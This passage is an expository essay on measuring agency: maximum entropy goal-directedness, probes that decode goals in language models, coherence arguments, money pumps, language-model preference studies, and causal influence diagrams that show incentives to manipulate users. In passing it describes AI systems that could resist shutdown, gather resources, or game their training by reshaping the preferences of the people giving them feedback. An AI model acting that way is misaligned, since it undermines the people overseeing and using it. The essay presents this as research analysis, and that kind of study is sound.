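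Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still collected the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer who saw only the runs with the door could not have noticed this attraction.

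They also trained a small neural network, known as a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within a square or two of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses in goal-directedness may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the grid.

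That figure needs some caution because there are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would fit a slightly wrong map by luck. The reconstructed map also explained the model's moves less well overall than the real map did (82.5 against about 87 per cent). Changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour, so it isn't clear that the model uses the map that the probe recovers to choose its moves.

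Evaluators may sometimes be able to estimate a model's beliefs without access to its internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single number representing a model's belief about a yes-or-no fact can predict the model's answers to many different prompts. The probabilities models stated when asked were fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models.

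In November 2026, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues published stronger evidence, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, that a goal inside a model can cause its actions. They gave the programming model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose output reveals the next job before the model starts on it. When they decoded this output at the indentation that opens a new line of code, they got a correct description of the next job over 90 per cent of the time. When they transplanted the output into an unrelated C++ program, the model wrote code for the transplanted job, in C++, 96 per cent of the time.

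Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model keeps rereading the job list and comparing it with the code so far, so it doesn't seem to hold on to its goal as a person would. Models of this size also don't reliably stick to a goal when an unexpected obstacle appears. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale on which a system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. On this scale, the model appears to have a modest degree of purpose. Every goal in the experiment came from the prompt, so the results don't show whether the model has any goals of its own.

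Some evaluators measure goal-directedness by reading what models write. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) covers games of Risk, a board game about conquering the world. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, compared with 3.1 per cent for Claude, 1.4 per cent for Kimi and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on turns when they didn't. But nearly all of the turns that mentioned it must have been Gemini's, so the gap may only show that Gemini played well. A model can also play to win without mentioning that goal in its plans.

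### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. It raises several objections, some much better than others.

**Goals have no natural level of detail.** A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals may predict the same behaviour. Swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first can help distinguish these goals, but one can always split a goal more finely, and nobody can run every trial.

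Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an AI's past behaviour may not be enough to predict its choices in a new situation, even when its goal is known. Their example is a medical AI that picks the better of two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both in its usual patients. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the AI might consider one treatment better than the other by up to 0.8, or worse by up to 0.4. Observers can sometimes rule a decision out, and this is easier when the new situation was already common in the old data. A goal-directedness score is therefore most trustworthy in the circumstances where the evaluator measured it.

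**Some goals are out of reach.** If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse is no more likely to get it by searching than by wandering at random. A stone that "wants" cheese but can't move has no way to get it either, nor does a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because a grid without cheese is a bad place to find out whether a mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the ability-adjusted score might handle these cases better, but it would be zero divided by zero.

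**Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are present.** If two mice in the grid each decide based on what the other will do, the causal graph contains a loop. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A partial solution is to score one mouse at a time and treat the other's policy as part of the environment. If the first mouse successfully misleads its rival by walking away from the cheese, MEG will then count walking away as the move that earns utility. This approach fails when the rival keeps learning, because the score goes out of date. Most people and many deployed AI systems interact with others that keep learning.

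**Internal goals may have no fixed form.** Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier couldn't tell from their weights which task each had learned. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success by reading the activity of one model at work instead of the weights of many, but the goal wasn't in one place. When they cut off the 122 heads from the job list, the model could still largely do the next job. Its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250.

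Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Abel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about frames. Evaluators can accept these conditions and should report a MEG score with its task, variables and candidate goals.

### Scoring a person

The mathematics of MEG comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied an early version to people in 2008, using GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to infer what the drivers wanted from a route. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal someone has, whereas MEG measures how strongly their behaviour points to that goal. Everitt and colleagues also took some of their tests from psychology. To check their results, they counted how often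 a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, much as psychologists time how long people work on anagrams that may have no solution.

Still, most of a person's life is harder to score than a taxi route, because MEG requires knowing what would have happened under other choices. A road map provides this for a driver, but nothing comparable exists for a marriage or a career. People also act on false beliefs, so a man who drives to a shop that closed last week may look aimless. A prisoner who thinks only of going home has a MEG of zero for that goal if nothing he does can affect his release. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of power, knowledge or skill, and reading it as a lack of will could be unjust to a poor or disabled person.

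It can also be impossible to tell a goal from a mistake. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the hope, or may want to be richer and misjudge the odds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation won't settle the matter. An agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves the same as one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Because of the same symmetry, MEG ignores the difference between success and failure.

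### Does being predictable mean more agency or less?

A high MEG means that a goal makes someone easy to predict. Yet Mitelut and colleagues, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, suggest that predictability may be a sign of lost agency. They imagine a test in which an AI tries to predict a person's future choices. Once the AI succeeds often enough, for example more than 30 per cent of the time, it "can be said to preempt human agency". They also expect that AI systems that aim to satisfy people will make those people more predictable, because simple wants are easier to satisfy.

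The 30 per cent can't be meant as a general threshold. A coin toss correctly predicts a choice between two options 50 per cent of the time, but picking the right film out of a thousand 30 per cent of the time would be remarkable. MEG avoids this problem by subtracting what random guessing achieves. The disagreement about the sign remains, and two cases help to test it.

An honest building inspector examines twenty buildings, about half of them unsafe. Builders offer her money to pass the unsafe ones. She gives the correct verdict every time, as everyone who knows her expected.

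A gambling addict goes out on twenty evenings. Each evening, only one of the two bars near his home has a slot machine available. He always goes to that bar, although he promises himself every morning that he won't.

The inspector and the addict each made twenty two-way choices and reliably brought about one outcome, so both have a MEG of 13.9 nats, hers for correct verdicts and his for playing. An AI that knew them could predict both perfectly, so both would fail Mitelut and colleagues' test. Neither measure can distinguish them, because they don't differ in how predictable they are. We would wrongly call the addict self-determined if we took a high MEG as a sign of self-determination, and wrongly conclude that the inspector had lost hers if we took predictability as a sign of its loss.

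What does separate them is whether they endorse what they are doing, which is roughly Frankfurt's point about second-order desires. One could build this in by asking each person which goal they want to be guided by and computing signed MEG for that goal:

| Person | MEG for the goal that fits best | Predictable? | Signed MEG for the goal they endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector | 13.9 | Yes | +13.9 |
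| Addict who wants to stop | 13.9 | Yes | −13.9 |
| Gambler who is happy to gamble | 13.9 | Yes | +13.9 |
| Someone who picks a bar by tossing a coin | About 0 | No | About 0 |

The last row is a further problem for treating unpredictability as agency. Someone who makes decisions by tossing a coin is impossible to predict reliably, but doesn't seem to be taking charge of their life.

The signed score has its own faults. An addict who resists on half the evenings gets zero, the same as the coin-tosser, though he may be struggling every night. The score also relies on what people say they endorse. The medical student whose parents chose her career would get a high positive score if she now says she wants to be a doctor, and so would someone whom an AI assistant had talked into a new ambition. So the score can reveal a conflict between what people do and what they want, but it can't show where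 the want came from.

Psychologists have another test, which separates habit from goal-directed action but can't always show whether a person has lost control. They make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. If slot machines stopped paying out, somebody who played for the money would stop, and somebody who played out of habit might not. But addicts don't always act out of habit. An addict who crosses the city to find a working machine, and borrows money on the way, is pursuing a goal very flexibly, even though he has lost control of his gambling.

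Mitelut and colleagues also cite brain-scanning experiments in which simple classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, several seconds before they moved. Most of the choices were like pressing a left or a right button, where people have no reason to prefer either, so the experiments are weak evidence about choices that people make for reasons. People can also be predictable because they have good reasons for what they do. The inspector's friends know that she won't take a bribe, but that doesn't make her less of an agent.

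A better version of the worry is about how the predictor uses the prediction. Suppose a betting company learns that the addict is weakest on Thursdays after work and sends him a free bet then. The company is using the prediction to decide which choice he faces and when. The inspector's friends don't use their predictions this way, and if a builder tried to, no offer would change her verdict.

A rise in predictability may also be worth watching. If people become much easier to predict after using a new app for a year, the app may have narrowed what they want. The rise could have a harmless cause, so it is a reason to examine how the app affected them and to ask them about it.

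## Testing whether choices are coherent

A MEG score needs a candidate goal, and an evaluator may not know which goals to try. Tests of *coherence* don't need one because they only check whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another, usually by the axioms of expected utility theory. Some alignment researchers have also hoped to use coherence to predict what very advanced AI will be like.

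### The axioms and the money pump

The four axioms concern preferences between options whose outcomes may be uncertain:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water.
- Independence: an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 30 per cent chance of tea to a 30 per cent chance of coffee, if the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases.
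- Continuity: if tea is better than coffee and coffee better than water, then a gamble between tea and water beats coffee when tea is likely enough, and loses to coffee when tea is unlikely enough.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

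Even a sensible-looking rule can break transitivity. Suppose a woman compares laptops two at a time and prefers whichever wins on more of three criteria:

| Laptop | Speed | Battery | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A beats B on speed and weight, B beats C on speed and battery, and C beats A on battery and weight, so her preferences form a cycle.

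Say she owns A and would pay €10 for any laptop she prefers to her current one. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and €10, and she accepts. She then trades C and €10 for B, and B and €10 for A. She now has the laptop she started with and €30 less. This is a *money pump*, and the dealer can repeat it until she runs out of money or changes her rule. Most people would change their rule fairly soon, and coherence arguments predict roughly the same of advanced AI.

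### What coherence was meant to show about AI

The argument goes back at least to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs it in order to attack it:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in none.
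2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument usually add that such an AI is likely to look goal-directed, gather resources and resist being shut down. If the argument worked, we would learn something important about systems nobody has built yet, whatever their design.

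### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is almost empty. For example, we can give a robot that twitches at random a utility function over entire histories of the world, with 1 for every moment at which it does what it in fact does and 0 for every other moment. The robot maximises this function perfectly and has no use for resources. Likewise, the laptop buyer could have wanted to own each laptop in turn, paying €10 each time. MEG has the same problem when an evaluator allows goals about the system's own actions.

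Shah argues that maximising expected utility doesn't imply dangerous behaviour unless we also know what kind of thing the agent cares about. Coherence alone doesn't imply that it cares about future states of the world. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this is technically sound but argues that Shah misses a connection between the two.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to supply the connection. She first argues that pressure towards coherence is relevant to AI risk if it makes twitching robots rare and resource-gathering ones common, even if it rules out neither.

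Her second point is that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences, not just on those an observer could invent for it. In her example, Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only use. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes the upgrade was for. An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

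Pressure towards coherence can come from the AI correcting itself, its designers correcting it, or more coherent competitors displacing it. Reinforcement learning also penalises circular behaviour whenever the reward depends on the outcome. Grace expects the resulting changes to be small. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start preferring one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so pursue its existing aims more forcefully.

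Grace admits she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the independence axiom in experiments such as the Allais paradox. Her reply also assumes that the system has something like preferences. It seems to answer the claim that coherence is irrelevant to AI risk, but it replaces a supposed theorem with an empirical question about how coherent AI systems become.

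### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes the first step of the argument because none of the theorems cited for it proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage derive a utility function from axioms, but they aren't about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

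Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a carpenter for €30,000 a year and a job on a ferry. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 a year would make her prefer the carpentry job. If she still has no preference with the extra €100, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases. The woman swaps her carpentry offer for the ferry job, since she doesn't prefer either. She then swaps the ferry job for the same carpentry job at €29,000, since she has no preference there either, and ends up with €1,000 a year less than she was first offered.

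But her preferences didn't require her to make the second swap. She could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against her preferences. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can plan ahead. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since formalised this defence as a rule for choosing over time. The defence also matters for the other three axioms, because the most thorough set of money-pump arguments, by Johan Gustafsson, uses completeness to establish them.

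Shah replied with a small theorem. If an agent can say how much it would pay for any swap, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of swaps, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it establishes much less than expected utility maximisation. Shah agreed, and had himself noted that the theorem implicitly assumes completeness. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier authors had made a mistake or just left out an assumption.

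*Why Not Subagents?* gives a more substantial reply, which is that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only when both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John would refuse a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would refuse one from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore miss the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave them both with a pizza they prefer to the one they started with.

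They can do better by signing a contract in advance. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. An agent with incomplete preferences is like this pair, so it too would gain by completing its preferences.

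The argument is offered as a sketch. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and to think ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. It also depends heavily on the rule that either of them can veto a swap. Under Thornley's policy, the pair could accept anchovy for mushroom and later pepperoni for anchovy, because pepperoni is no worse than anything they gave up. They would get the benefit and keep the gaps in their preferences. The argument shows that one way of handling gaps is wasteful, but it doesn't rule out others.

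Incomplete preferences do have a drawback. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, they can't satisfy both independence and another plausible principle. Roughly, the second principle forbids preferring one lottery to another unless at least one prize in the first is better than at least one prize in the second.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preference gaps to make AI safer. An AI that has no preference between being shut down now and later, even when someone slightly improves one option, might not give up anything to affect the timing. If advanced agents tend to fill these gaps, training an AI to have them may not work for long.

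### Coherence in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how coherent language models' choices already are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which outcome it preferred. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each outcome was chosen.

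They then looked for a utility function that would explain the results. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that a language model need not give the same answer every time. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a gap in utility into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model is.

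Larger models were more coherent on nearly every test:

- Cycles appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Somebody who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent.
- The utility that models placed on a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes.
- Simple probes of the models' internal activity predicted their choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.
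- When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between goods. They fitted a utility curve to each good, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity, and then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might well deny this if asked directly.

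They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. There is good evidence that the models' choices are consistent, but newer work shows that values are only one of several sources of that consistency.

A model's answers may depend on the order of the options. If a model always answers "A" and each pair of outcomes is shown in both orders, every outcome will win half the time. The model will then seem indifferent between all outcomes in the averaged data, although it never compared them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looked for this effect in 20 models. On a set of questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Models with strong position biases had more cycles, and leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.60. On GDPval, a collection of work tasks, leaving them out weakened it to −0.25 across 13 models, a correlation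 that could easily be due to chance.

The paper keeps the biased models in its main results, on the grounds that their preferences are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable when deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but less so when studying its values, because a habit of picking the first option isn't a value.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture. Before choosing a one-token answer, a language model calculates a score for each candidate, which plays exactly the role of a utility in a standard economic model of choice. The scores were highly transitive, but they shifted with an option's position and with the other options on the menu. Models sensitive to one of these tended to be sensitive to both. Attitudes to risk differed by almost a factor of four between model families. To test whether the method can find a utility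 function when one exists, the researchers trained an open model to have a known attitude to risk, then accurately recovered that attitude from menus the model had never seen.

Other inconsistencies remain when the wording and order stay the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In the last task, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

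Their test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than chance would explain. But the test assumes every item is equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own variance. A single ranking can break the rule if the model is much less certain about A than about B and C. Such a ranking can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, except through chance in the sample.

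Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. For example, if a model ranks the laptops purely by speed a third of the time, by battery a third and by weight a third, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two-thirds. These majority choices form a cycle, even though each answer comes from a coherent ranking.

To measure the mixture, they calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when one ranking explains all the choices and rises as the weight spreads over more. For the runaway car, this number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS-20B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and 2.6 for answers pooled from many humans. They interpret the mixtures as plural values that a model absorbed from the many people who wrote its training data.

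The city comparisons make that interpretation doubtful. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, yet OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 on that task too. It may have been switching between guesses or rules of thumb. Some of the rankings in the moral task could have arisen the same way, so finding several doesn't by itself show that a model has several sets of values.

Researchers also have to decide how reliable a preference must be before it counts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compares models' judgements with all 5,040 possible rankings of seven moral principles. Its looser standard requires a model to agree with a ranking at least half the time on each pair of principles, while its stricter one requires at least 90 per cent. A model could pass the first and fail the second, so a claim that a model is "coherent" needs to include the threshold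 used.

None of these results measures goal-directedness. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without a single cycle and never act to bring one about, while a coding agent might keep working until a test passes and still give inconsistent answers about parrots. The museum question comes closer to action, but it only tests which painting a model names, not whether the model would act to save it.

### Where the tests came from

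Economists have long tested people in the same way. Sydney Afriat's efficiency index, a classic measure from the 1970s, shows how far a buyer's choices are from maximising any utility function.

Suppose a man buys only meat and lentils. In January meat costs €2 a kilo and lentils cost €1, and he buys 4 kilos of meat and no lentils, for €8. In March the prices are reversed, and he buys 4 kilos of lentils and no meat, again for €8.

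In January he could have bought his March groceries for €4, half of what he spent, so he seems to prefer the meat. In March he could have bought his January groceries for €4, so he seems to prefer the lentils. No single utility function that rises with both goods can explain both choices.

Afriat's index is the fraction to which we must shrink the man's budgets before the contradiction disappears. He has €8 each month and the alternative costs €4, so the contradiction remains until his budget falls to €4, which makes his index 0.5. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. People often read the index as a measure of waste, because a buyer with this man's apparent preferences could have done just as well with half the money.

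A money pump gives a related measure. If the man really preferred the lentils, a trader could buy them for €4 in January and sell them to him for the €8 he was willing to spend, then do the same with the meat in March. The total profit would be €8 out of the €16 he spent. But *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) explains that avoiding every money pump of this kind is a stricter requirement than maximising utility, because it also requires that an extra euro is always worth the same to the buyer. Someone who buys more coffee after a pay rise, even though its price has gone up, can fail this test without being inconsistent in any ordinary sense.

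Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used Afriat's index in an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant chose 25 times how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The rate of exchange between the accounts changed with each choice. The average index was 0.88. Men, younger people, and people with more education or higher incomes were more consistent. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education.

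The link with wealth suggests that the index captures something useful about handling money, but it doesn't show that wealthier people are more self-determined. Participants chose points on a graph, so comfort with graphs could help someone score well. Treating the index as a measure of self-determination would also mean concluding from a task about two accounts that less educated people run their own lives less.

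The score also depends on which budgets the test uses. If one budget is always much larger than another, the choices can hardly contradict each other, so nearly everyone will look consistent. Researchers therefore need to compare people's scores with those random choices would get on the same budgets.

### Is a coherent person self-determined?

Some philosophers connect coherence with self-determination. In *A Coherence Theory of Autonomy* (1993), Laura Ekstrom argues that a person's true self consists of the preferences and beliefs that they have accepted on reflection and that support one another. A person acts autonomously when they act on a preference that fits with the rest. Frankfurt doesn't require second-order desires to fit with a person's other attitudes in this way. Ekstrom sees the fit as a reason to trust what a person endorses, because they can defend a preference that agrees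 with much else in their outlook and will probably keep it.

Ekstrom's kind of coherence differs from the kind economists measure. A gambling addict who spends every spare euro on slot machines, whatever they cost, has an Afriat index of 1 because his purchases never contradict one another. Yet they conflict badly with his plans and with what he thinks is good for him. To measure coherence in Ekstrom's sense, a researcher would have to ask about his reasons as well as record his spending.

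Manipulation can produce choices that are coherent and that the person endorses. A woman torn between her family, career and religion might join a sect whose leader cuts her off from her friends, keeps her short of sleep and rewards her whenever she agrees with him. Two years later, all her choices might serve the sect. Her preferences would have no cycles or gaps, she could give a reason for everything she did, and she would sincerely want to have those preferences. On coherence and endorsement alone, she would score higher than before, although the leader had taken over much of her life.

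Frankfurt was willing to accept cases like this. He held that it matters only whether a person identifies with a desire, not how they came to do so. Many philosophers find that hard to believe. A defender of the coherence theory could instead require that people form their preferences by their own reflection, without coercion. This requirement seems sensible, but whether someone meets it depends on their history, which a test of their present choices doesn't record.

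The man with the meat and lentils shows the opposite error. Suppose he visited a slaughterhouse in February, thought about it for weeks and decided to stop eating meat. His index of 0.5 would then be a very poor measure of waste, because he got what he wanted in both months, and his change of mind may have been highly self-determined. Afriat's index classifies his choices as inconsistent because it assumes that one utility function covers the whole period.

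Preferential gaps are a similar case. The woman choosing between carpentry and the ferry violates completeness, but she isn't failing to run her life. Chang argues that people facing such hard choices can commit to one option and so help make themselves who they are. A test that rewarded completeness would score her below someone who had never faced such a choice.

A researcher could try to repair the index by dividing the record into periods and scoring each one separately. The man would then be consistent both before and after February. But somebody has to decide where the breaks go, and Shah's objection returns in a different form, because enough breaks can make any record look consistent.

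The repair also fails to separate the man from the woman in the sect, because her record could also show two consistent periods with a single break between them. They differ in how the break came about. He could have heard the arguments for eating meat, talked to his friends and gone back to it in April, but the sect leader made sure that she couldn't do the same.

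## Using causal influence diagrams to find incentives to influence people

The sect leader gained from changing what the woman wanted, and an AI system can also gain from changing what people want. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find such cases with a causal influence diagram, which designers can draw before they build the system. Designers check the diagram for an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has when it can raise its utility by influencing a variable.

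### The path test

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but it may have no way to bring that about. An earlier definition counted this as an incentive anyway. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) excluded it by requiring that the agent be able to affect the variable.

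In the diagram of the news app, the story affects the reader's opinions, which affect later clicks. Because the opinions are on the path from the story to later clicks, the app may have an incentive to change them. The reader's past clicks aren't on that path, because today's story can't alter them. Suppose the stories also keep the reader awake, but tiredness has no effect on clicks. Then the app has no incentive to keep the reader awake, even if every click-maximising policy does so.

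Formally, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows].

U is the utility under the optimal policy. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d, while the actual decision had all its other effects. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the expected utility, there is an incentive on X.

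Suppose one reader in ten is polarised. A calm story leaves opinions as they were, but an angry one raises the share of polarised readers to one in two. The average number of clicks that follow is:

| | Moderate reader | Polarised reader |
|---|---|---|
| Calm story | 4 | 6 |
| Angry story | 3 | 8 |

The calm story earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 clicks and the angry one earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5, so an app that maximises clicks shows the angry story. If readers saw the angry story but kept the opinions they would have had after the calm one, the app would get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 clicks. Since 3.5 differs from 5.5, the app has an incentive to control opinions. 3.5 is also less than the calm story's 4.2, so the angry story earns more clicks only because it polarises people.

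Everitt and colleagues proved that whenever a path exists, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. If stories only moved readers between two political camps that clicked equally often, the app would gain nothing by moving them. The absence of a path is more informative because, if the diagram is right, it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

The test also applies to AI systems trained on human feedback. A person's preferences lie on the path from the system's behaviour to the feedback it receives, so the system has an incentive to change them. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* discusses giving the person a second AI that points out errors and warns of manipulation. This may make manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove the path.

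### Removing the path

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead. A separate model predicts how many clicks each story would get from the reader with their original opinions, so the new opinions are no longer on a path to the utility. In the example, the app would compare 4.2 predicted clicks for the calm story with 3.5 for the angry one, and show the calm story. It would still be rewarded for finding stories that suit the reader.

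The company would lose 1.3 clicks per reader. The reader may lose something too, because the app now ignores changes in taste that they might welcome. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which the redesigned system keeps showing a user pictures of cats because it doesn't account for how a first panda post could change the user's tastes.

The discussion also points out that the redesign leaves the arrow from posts to opinions in place, so the system still influences people even though it no longer has an incentive to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes the same distinction in a more general version of the method. It uses the term "delicate state" for anything that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a user's preferences. Designers train the system to pursue only the effects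 on its reward that don't pass through the delicate state, so they don't have to decide which preferences people ought to have. But the system also isn't trying to keep preferences as they are, so it could still change them a great deal by accident.

Kenton and colleagues found a further problem with the redesign. Suppose the designers train the prediction model on ordinary click records, which come from readers whom earlier stories had already influenced. If readers started to react differently to angry stories, that would change the records, then the predictions, and then the app's policy. By the causal test for agents, the app would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Yet its diagram would look the same as that of an app whose model actually predicted the original reader's clicks.

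Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated this. They said the model must not absorb the effects of earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. But the diagram doesn't show whether anyone followed this advice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when the rules governing everything except the agent's decisions stay fixed while other rules change. An auditor therefore needs to know how the company built its prediction model as well as what the diagram looks like.

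### Is the person a variable or an agent?

So far the reader has been a chance variable, which follows from its causes by a fixed rule, perhaps with some randomness. Carey and colleagues treat people the same way in an example about a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. The diagram includes illness as a cause of absence, but not students' own reasons for staying at home.

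The modeller could instead make each student's choice a decision, with its own utility. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams*, which assign decisions and utilities to different agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how later researchers combined them with structural causal models. The diagram can then show what students know when they choose and what they gain from the choice. Treating attendance as a decision rather than a chance variable also makes it meaningful to ask whether the online lecture makes students better off by their own standards, or whether they would choose differently if they knew what was in the test.

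But a decision variable with a fixed utility represents only goal-directedness. To represent self-determination, the diagram also needs a variable for what the person wants, with arrows from whatever shaped it and an arrow to their utility. Even then, as with the medical student, the arrows wouldn't show whether the person had made the goal their own.

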